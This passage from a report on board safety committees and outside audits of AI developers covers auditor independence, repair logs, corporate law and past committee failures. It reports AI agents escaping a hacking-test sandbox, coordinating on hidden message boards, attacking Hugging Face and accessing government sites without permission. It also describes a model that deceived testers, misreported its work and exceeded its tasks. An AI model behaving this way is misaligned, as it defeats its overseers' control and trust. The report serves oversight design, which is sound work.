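Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either of the first two packages in their first review. But a committee should be wary of the minimalist one. An auditor can't tell from organisation charts whether controls work, which the Accord requires it to assess. A company that chooses when it is reviewed can also wait until it expects to pass.

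The choices depend on one another too. Hiring an evaluation organisation achieves little if it sees only policies, which an accounting firm could read just as well. An annual review is slow for a company that releases several models a year. The researchers discuss reviews triggered by a major release or incident as an alternative, but note that companies are likely to resist any review that could delay a release. A committee could use both, with a full review each year and a short one after any serious incident.

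### How much assurance an audit gives

Two audit reports can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much a reader can rely on an audit. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Usual length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Test access to one AI system and some internal information | Differences between documents and practice, and anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
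| 2: moderate | Several months | Deeper access to the main systems, samples of logs, decision records and interviews across the company | Problems in areas they didn't sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, relevant staff and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
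| 4: very high | Continuous | Also records that reveal tampering, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | New methods of evasion that nobody anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they described level 1 as the best of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for frontier developers. They set level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible but might become so during 2027 with enough investment.

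At levels 1 and 2, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The committee can learn a lot about carelessness from such an audit, but much less about concealment. If the directors suspect that executives are hiding something, they would want a level 3 audit, but nobody could yet provide one, so the directors would have to rely more on employees who contact them privately.

These sums are small for a frontier developer, but they could be a large part of the auditor's income, which creates a different problem.

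### Rules for independence

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid depending on any one client for a material share of their revenue. In other fields, the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. They don't recommend a figure for AI, but suggest the limit may have to be higher because the industry has so few companies.

A specialist auditor with no other clients would exceed both limits even if it worked for all six of the Accord's signatories and charged each the same, because each would provide about 17% of its revenue. A Big Four firm could easily stay within the limits because it has thousands of other clients, but it may also sell the developer tax advice or consulting. The researchers would keep such services strictly separate from auditing.

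Under the proposal, lead auditors should own no direct stake in a company they audit, and everyone else on the audit should disclose any shares they hold. The proposal sets no percentage limit on shareholdings and leaves some cases open, such as an auditor who invests in a fund that holds the developer's shares. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly, which would keep some of the best-qualified people from leading audits. Someone who recently left a developer could still work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question.

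An auditor's payment should never depend on the result. Even with a fixed fee, the auditor may feel pressure because it wants to be hired again or needs continued access to the company's models. Brundage and colleagues discuss having insurers, regulators, large customers or an industry-wide levy pay instead, but they don't choose among these because there is little evidence on which works best. At level 3, however, they would require the money to come from somebody other than the company, which rules out a board committee paying its auditor from the company's funds.

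Some of these ideas are already in AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which eight research organisations founded in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 rules out payment that depends on results, lets evaluators choose their methods, and requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. It also covers disclosure of who did the evaluation, its scope, and any limits on access or publication. A committee can put these terms in a contract immediately. But disclosing an auditor's financial dependence on its client doesn't reduce that dependence. The forum's founders also include METR and Brundage's organisation, AVERI, so organisations that may do this work helped write the standard for it.

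### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013), a study of factories in India.

In the state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their air and water pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could lose the client to one who didn't.

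Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In the control group, 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed the system over two years:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund, so plants could no longer reward or punish them.
- Staff from engineering colleges went back to a random fifth of the measurements and repeated them.
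- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate, judged by these repeat measurements.

The old system turned out to be largely corrupt. Auditors in the control group reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked in both groups of plants at the same time, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied. The difference therefore came from the rules and not from the selection of more honest auditors.

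The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The reductions were concentrated among the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment.

This is unusually strong evidence because random assignment rules out the explanation that cleaner plants chose better auditors. But the researchers made several changes together, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of each one alone. A company that copied only the flat fee might get little of the benefit.

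### Would the result carry over to AI?

In Gujarat, auditors knew how to measure soot but often chose to report false numbers. An honest AI auditor may still lack a reliable test, and better incentives would not fix that. The Gujarat result therefore applies best where the auditor can find the right answer but might be tempted not to report it.

Someone must also be able to check that answer. A second team can return to a chimney or reread a sample of alerts. If the auditors in the earlier example had read 299 alerts at half an hour each, rereading a fifth of them would take about 30 hours. A second team could also repeat a capability test if the company kept the same version of the model. It couldn't check in the same way whether a 24-hour deadline is safe enough, because two competent reviewers could reasonably disagree. Compliance reviews would therefore benefit more than adequacy reviews.

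Random assignment requires several qualified auditors. Gujarat had many, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Some of them will have worked for the developer they would have to audit. A lottery between two suitable firms would still make it harder for management to pick a friendly one, but each firm would know that it was likely to audit the same developer again soon.

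Finally, the plants had a reason to act on honest reports, because the reports went to a regulator that could punish the plants. Under the Accord, reports go to the company's own directors. If the directors do nothing about a report that finds problems, a more honest auditor may leave them better informed without changing what the company does.

A committee can still copy much of the design. It could draw up a shortlist of qualified auditors, choose among them at random, pay a flat fee that management can't reduce, and hire a second team to repeat a fifth of the checks. The six signatories could go further by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign the auditors.

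### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around the isolation of a hacking test, exchanged messages on an improvised message board and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, alongside an outside one (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, jointly produced the outside report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

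OpenAI agreed the terms with the outside reviewers on 29 July. They took no payment, although they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data. OpenAI first invited them to its offices for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. It had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the reviewers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set. In total, they spent six days there, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

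The investigators also tested whether the data were complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to find each one in the transcripts. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any auditor can similarly compare two records that should match. But OpenAI supplied both records, and the investigators could not search its systems themselves.

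METR also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. METR had too much material to read, so it used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse much of it. That model had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but could not rule this out.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires complete transcripts, staff interviews, searches of the training data and the ability to run every model involved. In this case, METR got nearly complete transcripts and interviewed staff. The model was unavailable, and the investigation did not cover how its behaviour had arisen in training.

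OpenAI had also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, although it has said that its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise the company's systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour.

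The investigators' scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach went, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were. Greenblatt (2026) added in a summary that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Their work was therefore a valuable account of the agents' behaviour, but it did not review OpenAI's compliance or whether its controls were adequate.

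OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. In return, the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone as well as making corrections.

METR acknowledged that it relies on good working relationships with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its decisions about the draft, though it stands by its conclusions. METR had refused OpenAI's money, but it still depended on companies for access. That is a good reason for a committee to guarantee an auditor's access for several years in advance, so that one critical report can't end it.

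METR describes an agreement with OpenAI and mentions no role in it for the Safety and Security Committee. The directors may have approved the investigation or read the findings privately. If the committee had commissioned the investigation, it could have asked about the safeguards and repairs, which matter most for deciding whether testing should resume.

### Terms for the auditor's contract

The committee should choose the auditor itself, as US law requires audit committees to do for company accounts. Management can point out a conflict of interest but should not have a veto. A single term of, say, three years would give the auditor time to learn how the company works without having to worry about renewal. The fee should come from a budget that only the committee controls.

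The contract can list the subjects the auditor must cover, but the auditor also needs freedom to follow a problem into areas not on the list. In the Hugging Face case, an auditor with that freedom could have looked at what happened in May.

Companies have a fair reason to worry about giving outside auditors access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest precautions like those described earlier for internal auditors, along with a log of every file a reviewer opens. If the company still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. Otherwise, management could improve its results by hiding records.

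As with internal audit, the committee should receive the draft on the same day as management, and the final report can include management's objections. The auditor should make the final decision on tone and emphasis. An arbitrator can settle disputes about secrets without delaying the rest of the report.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the board the full report and the public a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. The contract should fix the publication date before anyone knows the result. If the company can decide afterwards whether to publish, it will be tempted to release only good reports, and outsiders won't know how many bad ones it withheld.

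### What the law requires

Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to making outside audits routine, with annual independent audits from 2028. Until then, a developer could rely throughout 2027 on whatever audit it arranged for itself under the Accord.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state license private bodies to certify AI developers and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection could persuade companies to accept audits, but it would also give them a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad legal shield in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. The register would help a committee check an auditor's record, although registration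 doesn't establish that the auditor can judge a frontier model.

In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring. Neither that order nor the Accord legally requires a developer to hire an outside auditor.

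### Which auditors the signatories have named

The Accord names no auditors, as the National Law Review commentary points out, and the government has no role in choosing or approving them. When the companies met officials on 3 December 2026, they had until the end of the month to hire an auditor, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of the six appears to have publicly named one for the Accord by that date.

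Two of the companies have arrangements that could develop into an outside audit. OpenAI has embedded assessors from Apollo Research and three other organisations, and Anthropic has promised to give METR access. It isn't clear whether either company intends these outsiders to be its auditor under the Accord. An assessor who works alongside the staff can notice problems early, but noticing problems is different from signing a conclusion about whether the company's controls work.

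The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before their board committees are supposed to meet. OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety committees that could choose an auditor in time. At a company without one, management will probably have hired its own auditor before the committee first meets. The directors could partly correct this by treating that contract as temporary and choosing an auditor themselves within six months.

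## Acting on what the audits find

An audit makes a company safer only if somebody fixes the problems the auditors find. The Accord makes the committee responsible for ensuring this but provides no procedure for doing it.

### From finding to repair

Each finding needs a severity rating, an owner, a deadline and a test of whether the repair worked. The auditors choose the rating, and the committee settles any dispute with management about it. The owner should be one named executive who controls the staff and money the repair needs. If a department owns the problem, the directors have no single person to question if the repair is late.

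Deadlines for fixing problems should depend on their severity. A committee might give management six weeks to fix a high-severity problem, three months for a medium one and six months for a low one. After a critical finding, the company would stop the affected activity immediately and restart it only once the problem is fixed. Only the committee should be able to extend a deadline, and the records should show the original date.

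Someone other than the person responsible for a repair has to check it, and the check has to test whether the original danger remains. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI tried to fix its test systems after a server crash. Its security team blocked a route that AI agents had used to gain extra privileges, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server. But by 8 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

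The engineers had fixed the faults they knew about. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board that another team had noticed in May. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A better closing test would have been for somebody outside the repair team to try to get out of the rebuilt network by any route. That might have revealed the remaining weakness before the evaluations resumed.

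If an owner misses a deadline, the chief audit executive should tell the committee's chair the same day. After two weeks, the owner should explain the delay to the directors in person. After a month, the company should suspend whatever activity the missing control was meant to make safe, unless the committee votes to let it continue and records its reasons. Without an automatic consequence like this, the owner loses nothing by delaying a repair. The deadlines also make it harder for bad news to be delayed as long as it was after the Medicare breach.

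### Reading a repair log

The fictional company whose weekend staff closed 131 alerts unread might keep the log below. It covers the second and third quarters of 2027.

| Finding | Severity | Owner | First deadline | Status on 30 June | Status on 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff who changed teams kept access to agent logs | Medium | Head of IT | 23 March | Open, new deadline 31 July | Open, new deadline 31 October |
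| 2. Weekend staff closed serious alerts unread | High | Head of agent operations | 11 June | Owner reports the repair complete; retest under way | Closed: all 299 alerts in the retest had a proper review |
| 3. Engineers ran hacking tests without proof that the network was sealed | Critical | Head of evaluations | Tests stopped on 20 May until repair | Closed: outside testers could not get out | Closed: a surprise check in August found no problems |
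| 4. A filter misses requests for help with biological weapons in some languages | High | Head of consumer products | 31 July | Open, on schedule | Owner accepted the risk on 28 July |
| 5. Night staff in the research division closed serious alerts unread | High | Head of research computing | 15 October | Not yet found | Open, on schedule |

Management could accurately summarise the September position as "two findings closed, one risk accepted, two repairs on schedule and none overdue", but this would hide three problems.

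The first finding is 191 days past its original deadline, but it doesn't appear overdue because management has moved the date twice. Removing old access rights is routine work, so a director should ask what prevented it each time. Either the head of IT lacks the staff to do it, or no senior manager cares whether it gets done.

Nobody has repaired the fourth problem. Accepting a risk means choosing to leave it in place, which can be sensible when a repair would cost far more than the harm it prevents. Three days before the deadline, the executive who would have had to pay for this repair accepted the risk on behalf of people who might die in an attack. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' Standards, a chief audit executive who believes management has accepted too much risk must raise it with the board if management won't reconsider. A charter can go further by letting only the committee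 accept high or critical risks, for no more than six months at a time.

The fifth finding repeats the second in another part of the company. The weekend repair worked, but it seems nobody asked whether other teams had the same batch button or too few reviewers. The directors should give the new finding to an executive senior enough to fix the cause everywhere, and ask the auditors to look for the same cause in every team that handles alerts.

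The third finding was handled properly. The tests stopped at once, outsiders checked the repair, and the auditors later returned unannounced to see whether it had lasted. If every critical finding on a log were handled this way, the directors could reasonably worry less about the overdue access rights.

### When a finding should stop a release

An audit finding that a safety control is faulty should stop a release if the company relies on that control to prevent severe harm and has no other tested safeguard that would prevent it. A release should also stop if management withheld the evidence auditors needed to tell whether such a control works.

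Suppose the fictional company plans to release a model with much better knowledge of biology on 8 October. The faulty filter should stop the launch, because an attacker could get the new model's help by writing in another language. The company might release the model without its biology skills, or only in languages where the filter works, if testers confirmed that users couldn't get round the restriction. The unread alerts in the research division wouldn't justify delaying customers' access, but they might justify stopping the division's night runs. The old access rights alone wouldn't justify stopping anything.

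Who makes the decision should depend on how urgent it is. In an emergency, staff on duty must be able to stop a run without asking anyone. OpenAI introduced a useful version of this rule after the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its most serious alerts now page the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, though "expected" is weaker than "required".

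The committee should decide whether to restart an activity after a critical finding, and whether a release can go ahead while a high or critical finding remains open. Its authority to do so depends on its charter, which at OpenAI gives it the power to halt releases. The auditors supply the evidence but shouldn't make these decisions.

A stop order also needs to state what must change before work can resume and who will check. On 7 May, the fictional company's auditors had asked whether it should suspend weekend runs of highly capable agents until a second reviewer started. The directors could have ordered the suspension until 11 June and required internal audit to confirm that the reviewer was trained and on duty. The company would have lost five weeks of weekend runs, a small loss given that an agent had already tried passwords on another team's server without anyone noticing.

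### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Stopping a major release could cost far more, and managers, employees and investors might all resist. The best-known test of whether an AI developer's board can overcome such resistance began on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman.

Three of the board's six members were executives, namely Altman, board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner. Sutskever and the outsiders voted Altman out. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave the public and the staff no examples.

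Their legal position was strong because investors had no vote on who ran OpenAI. But Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, heard the news only minutes before the public. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that money at risk.

Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened in a letter to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it, as did Mira Murati, the board's first interim chief executive. Late on 21 November, the directors agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept his seat, and he later joined the Safety and Security Committee.

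The directors had felt poorly informed for some time. Toner later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. McCauley testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the board lacked "a high degree of confidence that we were informed" (Courthouse News, *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*). Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

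KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI. The case was about whether they had wronged Musk, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the reconstituted board, concluded in 2024 that trust had broken down between Altman and the directors. It found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal and that Altman's conduct had not required it.

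The 2023 dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive is imperfect evidence of how employees would react to a safety stop. Employees are much less likely to resign over a two-month delay than over the loss of a popular chief executive just before a share sale. A committee that halts a release can also explain its reasons and point to an auditor's evidence, whereas the directors in 2023 asked everyone to trust them. But if management defied a stop order, the board's last resort would be to dismiss the chief executive, and in 2023 that decision was reversed within days after most employees threatened to resign.

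### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed important work several times in August and September 2026. These decisions show that a developer will sometimes accept the drawbacks of a pause, but they show little about its board committee.

After discovering the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned training run. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. It then slowed Astra's development, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

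OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. But smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains, so the pause put little of the company's current revenue at risk.

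The largest run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level but judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The company launched the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI had evidence for its decision from simulated tests based on the Hugging Face attack. An older model without its usual safeguards tried to attack off-limits systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself. Not For Private Gain also points out that OpenAI had promised to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the critical level, but had not done so when it gave Astra that rating. The company therefore worked out the conditions for ending the pause while under pressure to end it.

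OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without permission. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Because that condition depends on the company's own confidence, an auditor couldn't test whether OpenAI had met it.

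On 28 September, OpenAI announced it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

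It is not publicly known whether management or the Safety and Security Committee made any of these decisions. OpenAI's statements of 18 August and 1 September use "we" throughout and mention neither the committee nor the board. Altman, an executive, defended the August slowdown in public, and Jain, another executive, explained the September decision. The committee was supposed to oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but overseeing an investigation is different from ordering a pause.

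Management probably made the decisions. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides on releases, and the board can reverse those decisions. The committee may have approved the pauses, pressed for them in private or learned of them afterwards. Kolter's testimony about two formal requests for delays dates from May, so it can't refer to any of these events.

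If management did decide, OpenAI deserves some credit. Toner told NPR in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that delaying GPT-6.1 Astra was a good decision. She also warned that all the leading developers were in a race, and questioned whether the public could trust them to handle risk properly with a competitor close behind. OpenAI had accepted a competitive disadvantage in August, because Anthropic was saying it did not need to pause its own most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that this could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public.

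Holding back GPT-6.1 may have been easier because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Altman was also calling for the industry to slow down, and the announcement came the day before AI executives met Trump. The pauses are good evidence that management will stop work when it agrees there is a problem, but they do not show what would happen if the committee saw a danger and management wanted to continue.

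### What Delaware law requires of directors

Directors might be more willing to insist on a stop if they could be sued for failing to oversee safety. Delaware law recognises such a duty of oversight. In the leading case, *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), shareholders sued the directors of a healthcare company for failing to prevent illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The company paid about $250 million to resolve claims about those payments.

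The judge, William Allen, approved a settlement and thought the directors would probably have won. But he wrote that a board must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting important information to the directors. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this duty in 2006 and said that directors breach it if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then knowingly fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring clear warnings. In both cases, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

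Judges usually dismissed such claims at an early stage. More claims began to get past that stage after *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker. In 2015, listeria bacteria in its products caused an outbreak in which three people died. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers.

A shareholder alleged that Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no rule requiring managers to report on it and no regular time to discuss it. Managers had received alarming test results in the years before the outbreak, but the board's minutes contained no sign that the directors had heard about them. Blue Bell replied that it had food-safety manuals, regular government inspections and occasional audits. The Supreme Court held that these did not amount to a system for informing the board. Food safety was "mission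 critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make some effort to monitor it themselves.

The ruling let the lawsuit continue without finding the directors liable, but the parallel with AI is close. Even if a developer has a safety framework, red teams and outside evaluators, its directors could breach the duty if they made no effort to get the results. Shareholders later used the same argument against Boeing's directors after two fatal crashes.

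### Why a weak committee may be enough in court

Directors can be held liable more easily for having no reporting system than for having a poor one, because shareholders must prove bad faith. A judge can infer that directors did not try if the minutes never mention safety, but members of a committee that met four times a year to look at slides of green status markers did try, however badly. Delaware also lets companies protect directors from paying damages for carelessness alone.

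A case about SolarWinds, a software company, shows how lenient courts can be about weak board oversight. In 2020, it emerged that Russian hackers had inserted malicious code into an update that reached thousands of the company's customers. Two of the board's committees were responsible for cybersecurity, but shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed it for more than two years before the attack. A Delaware judge dismissed the claim in 2022. He considered the reporting between the committees and the board "subpar", but did not think it showed bad faith.

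It also helped the SolarWinds directors that the shareholders had not identified a law the company knowingly broke. Delaware courts have mostly applied the duty to illegal conduct and have been reluctant to hold directors responsible for taking business risks. Breaking a promise in the Accord isn't illegal, so it would be weak grounds for a claim. Violating California's SB 53 would be stronger grounds, which gives directors a reason to monitor compliance with the safety framework the law requires their company to publish.

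Even a successful claim would do little for the public. Shareholders bring it on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company, often paid by the directors' insurance. People harmed by a model would have to sue the company under other laws. A board can greatly reduce its members' legal risk by creating a committee that meets regularly and keeps minutes, even if this doesn't make an accident less likely.

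Directors of an ordinary Delaware company are supposed to serve its shareholders' long-term interests. They can usually justify delaying a dangerous model by arguing that an accident would hurt the business, but that argument is harder to make when most of the harm would fall on outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, so they can defend an expensive delay more easily. OpenAI's directors should find it easier still because of the mission-only rule in the agreement with California.

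Public benefit status does much less to punish directors who fail to order a delay. The statute gives members of the public no right to sue over how directors balance competing interests. Only shareholders can sue, and they must together hold at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. A court will generally accept the directors' decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a conclusion that a sensible person could have. The ordinary duty of oversight still applies. OpenAI's committee belongs to a nonprofit without shareholders, so the state attorneys general are the main outsiders who can enforce its members' duties.

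Defenders of the *Caremark* duty can reply that many boards ask for reports because of the threat of liability. After *Marchand*, law firms advised boards to identify their mission-critical risks, give a committee responsibility for them and put them on the agenda. Directors may follow this advice even if they would probably win a lawsuit, because defending one can take years and expose embarrassing documents. Even a committee formed only to protect its members might receive a warning that nobody would otherwise have sent them.

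This reply gives good reason to think a board will have a reporting system, but less reason to think the system will be any good. The duty's second part helps somewhat, because a report creates a record of what the directors knew. Before suing, shareholders can often inspect board minutes and the papers that directors received. If agents escaped through a fault that had been on the repair log for 191 days, the directors could hardly claim that they hadn't been told, and they would have to explain what they did about it.

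## Comparing the design with committees in other industries

Companies in other industries have had committees like the one in the Accord for decades, and some of them failed badly. Court cases and official inquiries have revealed much of what directors at five companies heard and what they did about it.

The five cases are famous because the committees failed. An audit committee that talks management out of a bad deal doesn't prompt a Senate hearing, so these cases can show how committees fail but not how often. The audit committee studies described earlier, which compared many ordinary companies, are better evidence of the failure rate.

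### Enron's audit committee

Enron, an American energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in businesses that it kept off its books. Its Audit and Compliance Committee had six members that year. Robert Jaedicke, the chair for more than ten years, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), only one of the six seemed to have limited familiarity with complex accounting. The committee could easily have met the financial expert rule that Congress wrote after the collapse. But three members had ties to Enron through consulting fees or donations to the institutions where they worked.

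The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, warned the committee in February 1999. At a 90-minute meeting, Andersen's partners handed out one page that rated the risk of Enron's accounting practices, and every issue on it had at least one "high" rating. A lawyer for one of the partners later said they had described some practices as "pushing the limits" or "at the edge". Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001. After the first warning, no director objected, asked for a second opinion or demanded more caution. Jaedicke testified that he didn't recall hearing that the accounting pushed limits, and that Andersen usually expressed comfort with the transactions when the committee asked about them in private.

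Andersen's partners spoke more frankly among themselves. In February 2001, fourteen of them met to decide whether to drop Enron. They discussed the conflicts of interest of its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, but kept it as a client. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting. Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron and had helped design some of the transactions it audited. Most of Enron's directors thought this close relationship was an advantage.

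The committee's best chance to intervene involved LJM, Fastow's own investment funds. The board had let him run these funds while they did business with Enron, so he had an interest in both sides of each deal. Other executives were responsible for approving the deals, which the committee reviewed once a year. In February 2000, the members received a single sheet listing eight deals, each described in ten words or fewer, and spent 15 to 30 minutes on it with Enron's chief accountant. A year later, they spent about as long on twelve deals.

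Enron's directors never asked to see the approval sheets, which were typically a few pages long. An inquiry set up by the board found that some deals had no approval sheet and others lacked the required signatures. The directors later insisted they had known of only three of the complex transactions called Raptors, but the second list of deals mentioned four, so anyone who counted them could have asked about the fourth.

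The directors blamed management and Andersen. Herbert Winokur, who had chaired the finance committee, testified that nobody could criticise directors for failing to fix problems that others had concealed from them. This was partly fair. Executives had not shown the outside directors an employee's letter warning that Enron might "implode" in accounting scandals. The directors also believed that Jeffrey Skilling, an Enron executive, was reviewing the LJM deals, but he said he had no duty to do so. But the Subcommittee concluded that much of what was wrong had not been concealed from the board.

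A safety committee could easily avoid the mistake over LJM. Whenever management presents a list, a director can pick three items and ask for the records behind them, which would have taken an afternoon for the LJM deals.

In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, Congress banned auditors from doing internal audits and many kinds of consulting for the companies they audit.

### Massey Energy's safety committee

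Enron's committee had the wrong information or asked too few questions about it. The directors of Massey Energy, then America's sixth-largest coal producer, knew about the safety problem but left the same man in charge of it.

Massey's board created its committee because of a lawsuit in which shareholders accused the directors of letting the company break safety and environmental laws. Under the 2008 settlement, Massey had to form a safety and environmental committee that reported to the board every quarter on compliance with mine safety law (Strine, *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, 2011). *Mercier et al v. Blankenship et al* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, 2009) names two of the committee's members, Daniel Moore and E. Gordon Gee, who had both been directors for years. Also in 2008, Massey pleaded guilty to criminal charges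 over a 2006 fire that killed two of its miners.

The number of federal citations for safety violations at Massey's mines rose every year from 2005 to 2009, when it reached 10,653. The directors found more comfort in the number of violations per inspection day, which was 1.03 in 2008, slightly above the industry average, and 0.92 in 2009, slightly below it. They attributed the rising total to tougher enforcement across the industry.

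Both sets of figures could be accurate, but a director could not have learned from either which mine was most dangerous. At Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia mine with about 195 workers, federal inspectors issued 48 orders in 2009 to withdraw miners because of serious violations that the company knew or should have known about. The mine's rate of such orders was nearly 19 times the national rate. An AI company's committee could similarly miss a serious problem if it relied on an average across all test runs, so it should also ask for the results from the worst team, model or month.

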